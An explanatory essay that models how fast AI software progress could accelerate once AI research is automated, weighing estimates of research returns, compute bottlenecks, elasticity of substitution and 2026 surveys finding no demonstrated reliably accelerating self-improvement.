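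To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who finish a given amount of work in half the time. Combining the two effects, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

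times as long as the previous one. If r is 1.2, this factor is 0.89, and if r is 0.7, it is 1.35. The table shows how long the doublings take, in months, if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 16.2 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| Tenth | 174 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, but the acceleration can be gradual. With r = 1.2, it takes about 20 doublings, or a little over eight years, before progress is ten times as fast as at the start. In the model, doubling times keep shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into the following year. Software can't improve without limit, so r must fall below 1 at some point.

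The model applies to selection as well as to design, but the factor of two in the formula depends on the improved AI contributing to the next improvement. Suppose r is 1.2 and an evolutionary search improves a network that plays no part in the search. If the amount of searching per month stays the same, successive doublings take 12, 21 and 38 months. A search for better training recipes can speed itself up even if the networks it trains do no research, because more efficient training reduces the compute each test needs. If the search can then test twice as many variants a month, the factor of two applies again.

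Whether later improvements become easier depends on how one counts the work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a positive recursive gain as a system helping to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. It also points out that improvements can come faster even while each one takes more work. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more researcher-hours than the last but 11% fewer chip-hours, because each AI researcher needs half as much compute as before.

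### Estimates of the return to research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI by comparing growth in the number of research papers with growth in software efficiency. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, and an r above 1 would imply acceleration. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extend well below 1, one of them to 0.4.

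Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements now take to double training efficiency, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

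The 76% figure looks too optimistic. It comes from a version of the model that includes λ, a separate measure of how progress responds when more researchers work at the same time. Chan and colleagues take an average value of 1.40 from Ho and Whitfill, which means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number should make progress less than twice as fast, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.4, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If the first doubling also takes 7.8 months, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the historical pace, the tenfold speed-up takes about 40 months.

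Counting papers is also a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, for example, which came largely from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out that work. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second approach, based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Its compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field had improved threefold. They guessed that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold.

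Cunningham and colleagues use a similar method and get a return of about 1, because they assume that research effort and efficiency both triple each year. This estimate may now be too high if total research effort has recently grown much faster than that without a matching rise in efficiency gains. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

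Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that training compute grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have depended on larger training runs, as much of the transformer's advantage did. If so, the true r would be lower when compute is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training stage, and including those could raise r.

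Using a single number for AI labour also treats making researchers better as equivalent to adding more of them. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. If greater intelligence helps research more than additional researchers do, the existing estimates of r could be too low. But nobody knows how much more research an AI could do if it were, in some sense, twice as intelligent.

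Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use similar estimates to forecast what would follow full automation. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. This range is wide, and the forecast is a judgement about many such uncertain quantities.

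### Experiments that cleverness cannot replace

The formula above assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. Critics object that AI research is largely experimental, and experiments need compute. A million brilliant researchers sharing the chips that a thousand used before can choose their experiments more carefully, but they can't run a thousand times as many.

Ho and Whitfill estimate how much a fixed supply of compute could matter. If compute contributes two thirds of research and labour one third, doubling labour alone multiplies research output by only the cube root of two, an increase of about 26%. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, successive doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, so progress slows instead of accelerating. Under this assumption, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 3, and all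 their central estimates of r are below 2.

Even this assumption places no ceiling on what labour can do, since enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. When it is above 1, plentiful labour can largely replace scarce compute. When it is below 1, progress can't exceed a certain speed however many researchers there are. If labour and compute matter equally at the start and the elasticity is σ, the greatest possible speed-up is

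2^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast.

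Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity for AI research itself, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If labs can easily replace people with compute, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, and they did. The estimate was 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 28% more compute per employee.

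But leading models also grew enormously, so labs may have needed more compute just to run experiments at a useful size. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all. In that case, adding AI researchers could not produce an explosion unless new ideas became so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers would produce one anyway.

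The data are not sufficient to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used one third as much compute for research as for training every year. If final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, as has been estimated, then research used nine times as much as training, although the two figures may define research differently. The exact ratio matters only if it changed over the decade. A large change could make both estimates wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

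The 2026 papers discuss the problem but don't offer a better estimate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experimental compute could hold back progress but leaves it out of its model.

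### Replies to the compute objection

Davidson's main reply, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), is that research depends on experiments, not on compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Davidson argues that this undermines the objection because both inputs to research would grow together. That would restore the full factor of two in the formula.

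The reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers always need to test ideas at close to the scale of the latest models, a general gain in efficiency makes the experiments and the final training run more powerful by the same factor, so a lab can run no more large experiments per final run than before. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If the number of such experiments limited progress in algorithms, that progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it has.

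This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, because it shows that labs have managed with fewer full-size experiments. But they may not be able to do so indefinitely. Magnusson and colleagues used small experiments successfully to choose training text, but such experiments can exaggerate the advantage of new optimisers. How strongly compute limits progress may therefore depend on the kind of improvement.

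Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could increase AI labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. This is weak evidence, but a manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 would limit even unlimited superhuman researchers to about the same speedup.

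A commenter on Davidson's post points out that the formula treats labour and compute symmetrically. If a lab's only computer were a person with an abacus, the formula would also predict that modern chips could make its research only a few times faster. That prediction is absurd, so either the formula doesn't hold over very large changes in either input, or the starting balance between them matters a great deal.

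Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute would make little difference until AI labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson still gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. So someone can reject the manufacturing estimates and still think an explosion of this size probably won't happen.

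The objection is harder to answer for an evolutionary search, because it has to score its variants and is less able than engineers to replace tests with reasoning. Efficiency gains speed up the search if they reduce the compute each test needs, but not if the tests have to grow along with the leading models.

### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

Full automation is still some way off, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research already feeds back strongly enough. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

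return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They assume a return to research of 1 and measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. If each point made research 15% more productive, a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research productivity, just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. Based on how much AI companies say AI helps their engineers, the actual figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, so without outside help the next doubling would take about a third longer.

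Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the figures behind the 9% may exaggerate how much AI helps. But they find that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Progress can speed up in the meantime, as METR found at Anthropic, while labs keep adding people and chips.

The three quantities can also change as research advances. If AI can improve only some of the procedures used to train a model, progress may speed up at first, but by Amdahl's law it stalls unless AI also starts to improve the others. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a growth spurt. Some procedures also have little room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

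Selection is especially likely to produce short periods of accelerating improvement, because it works best on components that are easy to score, such as the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved. A search might improve such components faster and faster for a while without accelerating overall AI progress for long.

The same problem affects research tasks that AI can't do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency provides more AI research from the same compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When all the tasks are necessary, adding AI workers helps less and less unless that share keeps shrinking. Much of the evolved agents' progress consisted of getting more attempts from a fixed budget. This is a gain in efficiency, and it may do little for the tasks that agents still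 can't perform.

Some steps also take time no matter how much AI labour is available. Chan and colleagues say that leading training runs can last three months or more. Developers might avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one. A loop that edits only the harness avoids that delay entirely, but without any gains from a better-trained model.

### What the 2026 surveys found

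According to surveys published in 2026, nobody has yet shown a self-improving system whose progress reliably accelerates. Hao Wu and colleagues' *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites another review that found limited evidence of persistent and compounding improvement. The paper itself argues that a better product is not evidence of a better process for making improvements.

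Most studies were not designed to detect acceleration. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu, finds that nearly all of them study what it calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against an evaluator it can't change. Such a system converges, so its progress should slow as it approaches the best score the evaluator can give. Far fewer papers study open-ended systems, which also change their evaluators or methods of improvement. The survey finds that unreliable feedback and limited compute hold these systems back, as does their tendency to degrade when they learn from their own output.

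The absence of evidence therefore supports the sceptics less than it might seem to. About three quarters of the papers in that survey date from 2026, so researchers have had little time to follow a system through many generations. The most advanced work also happens inside companies, and outsiders can see only what those companies publish.

Evidence of acceleration would need to cover more than a couple of rounds of improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap from November, argues that an improver can get better for a few generations without its progress continuing to accelerate. It recommends measuring each generation's gains along with the time and resources they took, and checking whether the gains carry over to other fields. AIDE²'s ignition test was inconclusive and covered only one of the many steps that would be needed.
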